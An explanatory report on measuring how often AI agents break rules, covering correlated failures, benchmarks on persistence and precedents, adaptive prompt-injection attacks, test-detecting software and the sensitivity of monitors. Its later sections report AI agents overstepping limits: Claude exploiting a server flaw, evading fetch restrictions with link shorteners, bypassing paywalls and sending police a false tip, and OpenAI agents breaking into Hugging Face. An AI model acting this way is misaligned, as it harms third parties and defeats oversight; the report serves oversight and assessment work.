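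Asking one model to check an answer repeatedly has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Clusters can also make a published figure unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate from the card.

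### Failures that come in bursts

A trial's outcome can also depend on the trials just before it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several causes. For example, a failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make another failure more likely, or the program may receive a run of difficult inputs, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather.

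In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the same researchers model failures with two numbers: *x*, the overall chance of failure, and *λ*, the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. If *λ* equals *x*, the trials are independent. Suppose *x* is 1 in 1,000 and *λ* is 0.9. Failures then come in bursts that last ten trials on average, so there are a tenth as many bursts as failures. This system gets through 3,000 trials without a failure about 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a system with the same failure rate but independent failures.

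In the extreme case, *λ* is 1 and the tests all pass or all fail. A system that fails one test in 10,000 on average then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

Salako and Zhao calculate the confidence of an assessor who thinks test results are probably independent but allows a small probability that they are positively correlated. Under the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs, confidence rises as clean trials accumulate, up to a point, and then falls towards zero. It can fall because a very long clean run is also what the assessor would see if the tests were too easy or the checker missed failures. The fall depends on using the least favourable prior. Preliminary results suggest that it matters much less if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

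### Correct actions that lead to a violation

Language models bring another kind of dependence, because an agent chooses each action based on text that includes its earlier actions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* avoids the problem by limiting its method to tasks that each start in a new session, but many agents carry out several tasks in the same session.

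*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model elsewhere. In one group of tasks, the small model handled refunds and had to withhold those above a limit unless a manager had approved them, a rule nearly identical to boundary A. In another, it deleted old files but had to keep any under a legal hold.

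Each session contained ten requests, and the model was not allowed to carry out the seventh. The researchers ran every session in two versions that differed only in the third request. In one version, the third request was ordinary. In the other, it resembled the forbidden request, but somebody with authority had lifted the restriction, so carrying it out was correct. For example, the request might involve a file whose legal hold had ended.

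All 13 models broke the rule more often after the correct precedent. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Violations after an ordinary request | Violations after a correct precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5 percent | 52.9 percent |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0 percent | 30.2 percent |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 percent | 23.4 percent |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 percent | 0.3 percent |

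These figures come from the settings at which each model showed the largest effect. Even at those settings, the difference could be due to chance for Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B. For most of the other models, it is much too large to be due to chance.

To find the cause, the researchers edited the session history. When they changed the record to show that the model had skipped the permitted request, the model also became more likely to skip the forbidden one. When they wrote the current status next to every item, at least 87 percent of the effect disappeared. The models seem to have copied their earlier decision without checking whether it applied to the new item. Further training on sessions with both kinds of item brought the share of sessions without a violation to nearly 100 percent in all eleven models that received it.

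A tester who gave Qwen3.5-9B only sessions without a precedent would have seen one violation in 192 and might have thought the model nearly safe. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole sessions. For the refund agent, the risk depends on how the shop runs it. An agent that starts afresh with each customer will rarely handle two large refunds in one session, but one that works through a queue of large refunds will often handle an unapproved refund right after an approved one. The study covers small models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

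### A different mix of tasks

A system's operational profile is the set of inputs and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. To calculate the violation rate in use, an assessor multiplies the rate for each kind of task by that task's share of the work and adds the results. The same system can therefore have very different rates for different users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the easier kind, about 87 percent of the answers would be right. With the opposite mix, about 59 percent would be.

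The paper also cites a study by Adams of faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Tests designed to find faults, such as red teaming, do not measure the failure rate in use.

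Benchmarks for AI safety have a similar limitation. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most people do not ask chatbots for harmful things, so this difference is expected. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because there was no large public collection of such attacks.

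An assessor can sometimes use a test result to bound the violation rate under a different operational profile. If no kind of conversation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and conversations of each kind are alike in both, then the violation rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. The shop's bound of 0.1 percent would become 1 percent. But no such factor exists for a kind of conversation that the test left out. If the shop tests its agent in October and conversations about unwanted Christmas presents first appear in January, the October result gives no bound for them.

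### Unfinished work and rules in documents

An operational profile includes the conditions in which an agent works as well as its tasks. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how much two of these conditions matter. They built 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university. In each scenario, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, the task might be to pay a batch of claims, one of which was on hold for a fraud review. An agent that kept the rule had to stop slightly short of the goal and report back.

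The researchers placed the rule either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own instruction. They also ran each task with and without what they call persistence. An agent with persistence was told to continue until the work was complete, and if it stopped early, the software sent it back up to six times. Twelve open models attempted the same tasks under all four combinations.

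| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2 percent | 43.6 percent |
| In the user's instruction | 4.7 percent | 8.5 percent |

Persistence increased violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and in 14 the increase was statistically significant. Half of the additional violations happened before the software had sent any agent back to work, so the opening instructions alone had a considerable effect. The position of the rule mattered even more. When the rule was in a document and the agent had persistence, 98.3 percent of violations came after the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so the agents had not simply missed it.

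The averages combine models with very different rates. With the rule in a document and persistence on, the rate ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers tested no proprietary models and used a single program to run the agents, so the averages do not transfer to whatever model the shop uses.

The comparison still suggests that a test can understate how often an agent will break a rule in use. The easiest test puts the rule in the agent's instructions and lets the agent decide when to stop. Under those conditions, models broke the rule 4.7 percent of the time on average. Many businesses would prefer to keep their rules in a policy manual and leave the agent to work unattended, and under conditions like these the rate was more than nine times as high.

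Every task in the comparison put the goal in conflict with the rule, so these percentages are violation rates per conflict, not rates for ordinary work. If one in 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations involves such a conflict, the agent faces 200 conflicts a month, and the lowest and highest averages in the table imply about 9 and 87 violations. If conflicts are a hundred times rarer, even the highest average implies about one violation a month. The shop has to find out from its own records how often conflicts occur, because the benchmark can supply only the rate per conflict.

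### Changes after the test

Test results describe the system that was tested. For a service built on a language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* counts the model's weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, retrievable documents, filters and request routing as parts of that system. An agent's tools are also part of it. Even small changes can matter. The paper cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart.

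Evidence gathered before a change still holds if the claim it supports depends only on parts that stayed the same. Auditors apply this principle to automated controls, such as a program that blocks payments above a limit. According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2022), the American auditing standard AS 2201 allows an auditor to keep relying on such a control without repeating the previous year's tests. Protiviti says companies generally retest the control every three years, or sooner if its configuration changes significantly, with exceptions for high-risk areas such as revenue.

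Changing the refund agent's language model affects the evidence that the agent seldom attempts large refunds without approval, but not the evidence that the payment service refuses them. Adding a tool can leave the shop less protected even if the model and the payment service stay the same. For example, if the shop lets the agent issue gift vouchers, the agent may be able to compensate customers without using the payment service, and the old claim about refunds above $500 no longer covers all the money that leaves the shop.

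Working out these dependencies by hand is slow in a large system. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes a procedure for reassessing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, after a change. The procedure identifies the claims about the system that the old evidence still supports. Where no analysis can settle this, engineers repeat the check if it takes little effort. Otherwise, they decide whether new evidence is worth gathering.

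Even when the claim does depend on something that changed, old evidence can still help if there is good reason to think the change made nothing worse. Zhao and colleagues had found that doubts about this assumption make the old evidence much less useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much that evidence is worth when the doubts remain. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city during the winter and will now drive there in the summer. The assessor begins with 80 percent confidence that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

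After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident in the claim. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, this minimum rises to 89.9 percent, about as much as it would rise after 120 more summer scenarios without a failure. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubts about the comparison limit how much winter evidence can raise confidence.

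The method requires some basis for the 90 percent. In the example, that basis is road conditions, since dangerous ones make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer scenarios. The software is the same in both seasons, and the researchers leave software changes for future work.

Similar confidence in a new language model is much harder to justify. A newer model may score better on general tests, but those scores are little evidence that it will stay within a particular boundary. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the model most affected by correct precedents was one of the newest. If the model is updated without notice, the shop may not know that it needs to justify anything. At a minimum, it should record which version it tested and decide in advance which changes will require new tests. Continued monitoring can catch some unannounced changes.

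### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Operational profiles describe how often inputs arrive when nobody is trying to cause a violation. Suppose one possible opening message in ten million would make the refund agent send a customer's address to a stranger. With 200,000 conversations a month, the agent would receive such a message by chance about once every four years, but somebody who discovered it could send it every day.

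Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Developers of defences have often tested them against a fixed set of known attacks. Such a test measures how well a defence stops those attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

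In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1 percent with a fixed set of attacks and above 95 percent with adaptive ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated the defences in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

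The researchers gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and few people would use that much to get an undeserved refund. But boundary B protects personal data, which is worth stealing in bulk, and once somebody has found an attack that works, others can copy it. The original results were accurate for the attacks tested, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

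Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 attacks, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one trial, not 100. An independent trial would need another attacker to start from the beginning. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 26 percent, and even that applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and resources. A more useful report would state how much effort the attackers made and what they could see, so that readers can judge whether a likely opponent would do more.

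### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. The best-known case is Volkswagen, which began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States for the 2009 model year and advertised them as clean. American rules limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease, to 0.07 grams per mile. Volkswagen's cars passed the certification test, in which testers ran them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds.

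In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. They fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove all three around California and the Passat to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens had met the emissions standard in laboratory tests on rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

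After the engineers published their results in May 2014, regulators in California and at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December it recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but the Californian regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained why emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory.

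In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had written software that recognised an official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The EPA announced that about 482,000 cars in the United States contained the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen put the worldwide number of cars at about 11 million.

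More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software. A thousand clean results would have given a tight upper bound, but only for cars on rollers. The engineers exposed the difference by measuring the same cars in both settings. The BMW also showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on an ordinary road, which made Volkswagen's explanation less plausible.

Language models can often recognise that they are being tested, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that this recognition has only a limited effect on behaviour, so it does not necessarily invalidate a test. At least for boundary A, the shop can check for a difference directly by comparing how often the agent attempts a forbidden refund in tests and in similar real conversations. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests, whether it was caused by recognition or by unrealistic test customers.

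## Whether a violation would be noticed

Comparing tests with real use works only if the shop can detect violations in both. If the checker (the person or program that examines the traces) finds no forbidden refunds, either there were none or the checker missed them. Auditors classify the risk of such a miss as nonsampling risk, because it can happen even when they examine every record.

### What missed violations do to the bound

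Detection sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real violations that the checking method detects. If a trial contains a violation with probability *p*, the probability of detecting a violation in that trial is *ps*. If *n* trials produce no detections, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on *ps*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/(*ns*).

If the checker has a sensitivity of 0.6, the bound from 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.10 to 0.17 percent. For the refund agent, that is about 330 conversations a month instead of 200. Another 2,000 clean trials would bring the bound back to 0.10 percent. With the original 3,000 trials, a sensitivity of 0.1 gives a bound of 1 percent, and a checker that cannot detect violations gives no bound.

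Sensitivity must also account for traces that nobody examines. If the shop's program checks 80 percent of conversations, because one chat channel's logs are stored elsewhere, and detects 75 percent of the violations in those, its overall sensitivity is 0.6.

The formula works best if the checker misses violations at random, but most checkers don't. Suppose the program for boundary B, which forbids sending personal data to people not entitled to it, catches every home address in the usual format but never catches a paraphrase such as "the blue house opposite the school". If six in ten violations use the usual format, *s* is 0.6. If the agent began to paraphrase more often, *s* would fall without any change to the program. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to a particular mix of violations, and the shop knows that mix mainly from the violations it has already found.

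### Planting violations

The direct way to estimate *s* is to plant known violations among ordinary traces and count how many the checker finds. For boundary A, the shop could insert a record of a $620 refund with no approval. For boundary C, it could insert a conversation in which the agent tells a customer that sale items are never returnable, although the shop's policy allows returns within 14 days. Human reviewers should not know which traces are planted, or how many.

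Suppose the shop plants 30 violations and the checker catches all 30. A checker with sensitivity *s* does this with probability *s*³⁰, which equals 0.05 when *s* is about 0.905. So a perfect score shows only that sensitivity is above about 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the checker misses three of the 30, this lower bound drops to about 76 percent. To show that sensitivity is above 99 percent, the checker would have to catch all of about 300 planted violations.

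This uncertainty carries over to the bound on the violation rate. Dividing 0.1 percent by 0.905 gives 0.11 percent, but each of those two limits can be wrong in 5 percent of cases, so the result can be wrong in up to 10 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the shop can calculate each limit at 97.5 percent confidence, which raises the bound slightly, to about 0.14 percent. This bound assumes that the planted violations are as hard to find as real ones.

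Planted violations are often easier to notice than real ones. Whoever writes them tends to come up with the same violations as whoever designed the checker, particularly if both are the same person or the same language model. Planted violations also tend to be clear-cut, because the writer needs to be sure that they count, while a real misleading statement may develop over six messages that each look harmless. Human reviewers will also stay alert if they find a planted violation in every twentieth trace. People who search for very rare things tend to miss more of them, a known problem for staff who check luggage X-rays for weapons.

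Replaying real violations from the past avoids some of this, but the shop only has the ones somebody found. It could also have two checkers examine the same traces separately, much as biologists catch fish from a lake twice to estimate how many it holds. Suppose reviewers find 20 misleading statements in a month, a program finds 15, and 12 are found by both. The program caught 12 of the reviewers' 20, so its sensitivity is about 0.6. If its 15 finds are about 60% of all the misleading statements, they suggest a total of 25. The checkers found 23 between them, so both missed about two. The estimated total is too low if both checkers find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, which seems likely. The method also relies on having found violations, so it can't be used on a clean record.

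### False alarms

A checker that flags anything suspicious will catch more violations, but it will also flag more conversations that contain no violation. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of conversations that contain none. The table shows how it would perform on the refund agent's 200,000 conversations in a month.

| Real violations | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
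|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,980 | 48 percent |
| 200 | 180 | 1,998 | 8 percent |
| 20 | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 2 | about 2 | 2,000 | 0.09 percent |

The checker is equally good in every row. The false alarms stay at about 2,000 because nearly all conversations are innocent, while the real alarms become rarer along with the violations. With 20 violations, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs about 168 hours, roughly a working month, to find 18 violations. A tired reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one, which makes the sensitivity of the whole process lower than the checker's 90 percent.

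The shop can't avoid the reading by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total. In the third row, the checker flags 1.009 percent of conversations. If the shop assumes a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it will correctly estimate a violation rate of 0.01 percent. If it assumes 0.95 percent, its estimate will be about 0.066 percent, more than six times the true rate. Few shops will know their false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

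A second checker can reduce the number of false alarms. If it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged conversations, it passes on about 16 of the 18 real violations and only 20 of the 2,000 false alarms. These numbers hold only if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. Two copies of one language model would probably flag many of the same innocent conversations.

### Language models as judges

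Since nobody can read 200,000 conversations a month, many companies have a language model judge them. The model receives a conversation and a description of the boundary and decides whether the conversation contains a violation. To measure the model's accuracy, people label a set of conversations and compare their labels with the model's.

A judge's agreement with human reviewers is often reported as a single figure, which can hide poor sensitivity. Suppose people find violations in 50 of 1,000 traces, and the judge misses 25 of these and wrongly flags 25 other traces. It agrees with the people on 95 percent of traces but misses half the violations. A judge that approved every trace would also score 95 percent. Using the judge's results in a bound requires its sensitivity and false alarm rate separately, both measured for the boundary in question.

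The human labels also limit what such a comparison can establish. The clinicians in OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so even a judge that matched one of them perfectly would disagree with another about that often. For boundary C, some of a judge's apparent mistakes will be cases on which careful people differ.

A check on the final state avoids most of these problems. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the database as it should be. For a file system, a program can record every file before and after a run and list the differences. Such a check will find nearly every violation that leaves the database or files changed, with almost no false alarms, regardless of what the agent wrote about its actions.

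But many violations leave no trace there. An agent can copy a customer's address into a message without changing the customer database, or delete a file and then restore it. The order of events can also be lost. A refund and its approval may both be in the final database even if the approval came ten minutes after the money was sent, and only the timestamps would show this. A check on the payment records is therefore much better than a judge for boundary A, but almost useless for boundary C, because a misleading statement changes only what the customer believes.

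### Claude on real websites

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent much of 2026 searching its own records for violations. It began with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice system that is supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a misconfiguration had connected some of these evaluations to the open internet, and Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems while being told it was in a simulation.

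Anthropic first relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (its word for traces) and disclosed three incidents on July 30. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

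Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (just under 2 percent) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Those four incidents served as a small test of sensitivity. By the same arithmetic as for planted violations, finding all four supports only the claim that sensitivity is above 47 percent. Even that overstates what the test shows, because Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like and all four came from evaluations built by one partner. Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these cases, which presumably made them easier to find.

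Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors examined transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs tests. That result covers only evaluations run inside the sandbox tooling. The monitors did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to outside systems being compromised.

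A search for severe incidents could find every one and still miss all the milder ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic extended its review to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those where it was meant to. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the four it already knew about and found no new ones. It then looked for milder cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites in ways that nobody intended.

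*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes four categories of actions by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a university's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. One of the restricted databases belonged to a state agency that charges for access, and some of the other websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

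The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on July 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), when the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time. The page contained no description of a suspect.

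Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A checker that compared the trace with this list of prohibitions could therefore have passed the trace. A check of Anthropic's own files would have found nothing, because only the police department's records had changed.

The police said the tip was marked as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

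Because of these delays, a record can look clean even when violations have occurred. A complete list of the incidents known on August 1 would have included neither the January break-in nor the false tip. Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet, and they set money aside for them. Suppose the shop finds 30 percent of violations within a month and 60 percent within six months. If it has found none in last month's 200,000 conversations, the upper bound for that month is ten violations. If it has still found none after six months, the bound falls to five. The newest part of a record is therefore the weakest evidence, although it is usually the part that describes the current version of the system.

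Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a violation rate from the October findings. Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. The review was also unfinished, because Anthropic had yet to scan a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and its own internal use of Claude.

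Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It says that its new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but Anthropic had already found these cases and probably had them in mind when it built the tools. A fairer test would use violations that the tools' developers had never seen. Even that test would not show whether the tools cover every route by which a model can act.

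### Whether the record understates the risk

Outsiders find it hard to judge a record that the developer compiled about itself. After OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, METR asked for independently led investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. An independent investigation can explain an incident, but only if somebody notices it first.

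METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Outside assessors could review a developer's record of misbehaviour by its models, then assess whether the record understates the risk. The first step alone would favour developers with poor monitoring, because they would have fewer incidents on record. The second step would remove some of that advantage.

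Anthropic's experience suggests that assessors would need a list of everything the developer did not search, because the January incident was missing from the record after the search left out the transcripts that contained it. They would also need to know what the searchers had counted as misbehaviour, since the false tip came to light only after Anthropic began to look for milder cases. Finally, they would need to know how sensitive the search was, preferably measured with violations they had planted themselves, and the usual delay between an incident and its discovery. They would need those figures to estimate how many incidents might be missing, because a short list could result from either a safe model or a poor search.

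The prospect of outside scrutiny may help even before the assessors start, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. But the public may not see much of what assessors learn. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research and not misbehaviour. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If a survey of misbehaviour followed the same terms, readers would learn whether the assessors thought the record understated the risk, but they might be unable to check the reasons.

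## Financial audit: sampling against an error that can be tolerated

Financial auditors have judged records compiled by other people for more than a century, and outside assessors of an AI developer's record would be doing the same. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, many early audits covered every transaction. Around 1900, companies grew too large for that, and auditors began to check a sample instead. Their later rules for how much to check start from the amount of error that readers of the accounts can tolerate.

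### Reasonable assurance and materiality

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, *AS 1101*, requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance about whether the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether due to error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of a reasonable investor.

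Accounts can therefore contain many errors and still deserve a clean opinion. Suppose the refund agent breaks boundary A (no refund above $500 without a recorded approval) ten times a month, with refunds of $600 each. These add up to $72,000 a year, which hardly matters to investors in a shop with sales of several hundred million dollars. An auditor could properly approve the shop's accounts unless the refunds pointed to fraud.

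*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, justifies accepting this uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is too great, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

Auditors also do not expect a sample to support the opinion alone. An appendix to the standard gives a formula that some of them use for planning:

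audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling test risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. The other three factors are the chances that the company's own controls, the auditor's broader comparisons (such as refunds against sales) and the detailed test of a sample each fail to catch it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and assumes that a misstatement will arise. If the controls would miss it half the time, and the comparisons would miss 30 percent of what the controls let through, the auditor can accept a 33 percent chance that the sample test misses it, since 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3) is about 0.33. With no other evidence, the auditor could accept only a 5 percent chance. The inputs are judgements, so the result is no more exact than they are, but the formula shows why auditors can accept samples that would look far too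 small as the only evidence.

### Testing a control

A control is a procedure that a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a manager to approve large payments. Each failure to follow a control is a deviation. Boundary A is a control, so each violation of it is a deviation.

The auditor first chooses a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviation at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence that it works, and 10 percent or more otherwise. These rates are stricter than they look because a deviation doesn't necessarily cause an error in the accounts. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper and correctly entered.

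A sample can make a control look worse than it is, in which case the auditor does some unnecessary work but usually still reaches the right conclusion. It can also make the control look better than it is, and the auditor then relies on the control too much and may miss a misstatement. Auditors choose a sample size that limits the risk of this second error, typically to between 5 and 10 percent.

Every item must have a chance of selection, and the sample should ideally cover the whole period. If a document is missing and the auditor has no other way to test the item, the auditor ordinarily counts the item as a deviation. This rule is useful for agents because it removes any advantage from incomplete logs.

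For a tolerable rate of 5 percent and a sample of 60 items, the PCAOB gives no deviations as an example of an acceptable result and two or more as an example of an unacceptable one. That leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgement. The exact binomial upper bound for one deviation in 60 is 7.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is above the tolerable rate, so the control fails on the statistics alone. The auditor must also find out why a deviation happened. A deliberate breach calls for a wider inquiry than a careless one, even at the same rate.

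### What six large firms do

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and two other international firms. Five of the six gave figures for tests of controls. The last column below shows the sample size each policy implies if the auditor expects no deviations, as the firms normally do when planning.

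| Firm | Confidence | Tolerable rate | Implied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–90 percent | 10 percent | 9–22 |
| 2 | 90 percent | 10 percent | 22 |
| 3 | 90 percent | 6–9.5 percent | 24–38 |
| 4 | 90–95 percent | 5–10 percent | 22–59 |
| 6 | 90–95 percent | 6–10 percent | 22–49 |

Christensen and colleagues give the range as 22 to 59 items. They leave out the lowest confidence levels, which they think firm 1 may use for audits without an opinion on the company's controls.

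The 59 comes from the strictest combination, 95 percent confidence and a tolerable rate of 5 percent. If exactly 5 percent of all items deviate, a random sample of *n* items contains no deviation with probability 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs that probability to be no more than 0.05. It is 0.051 at 58 items and 0.048 at 59, so 59 is the smallest sample that is large enough. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/0.05 = 60.

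Good controls often fail this test. A control with a true deviation rate of only 1 percent has about a 45 percent chance of showing at least one deviation in a sample of 59. Firms respond to a failure differently. Two said that their auditors may double the sample and accept the control if they find no more deviations. If auditors do this only after a single deviation in the first 59, the chance of accepting a control with a 5 percent deviation rate rises from 4.8 to about 5.6 percent. Another firm said that it seldom expands the sample, because it expects to find more deviations, and that it is more likely to change its other tests.

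The arithmetic also assumes random selection. Five firms let auditors pick items haphazardly, meaning without any system or random numbers, and only one of the five said it required a larger control sample to compensate. People who try to pick without bias often fail. They may avoid thick files or awkward customers. A program can avoid this bias by drawing a random sample from a log, which takes seconds.

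### Fifty-nine tool calls out of a million

Suppose the shop draws 59 of the refund agent's 1,000,000 monthly tool calls at random and finds no violation. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is just under 5 percent, so there could still be nearly 50,000 violations a month. If the shop instead draws the 59 from the 2,000 refunds above $500 and again finds no violation, almost 100 of those refunds could still lack approval.

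The size of the population barely affects the sample an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. The same 59 items support the same conclusion about the deviation rate whether the company made 5,000 payments or a million. But the same rate means far more deviations in the larger population. A tolerable rate of 5 percent allows 25 missing signatures among 500 approvals, and an auditor can reasonably expect other checks to compensate for those. For an agent that takes a million actions, it allows 50,000 violations, and few organizations have other checks that could cope with that many.

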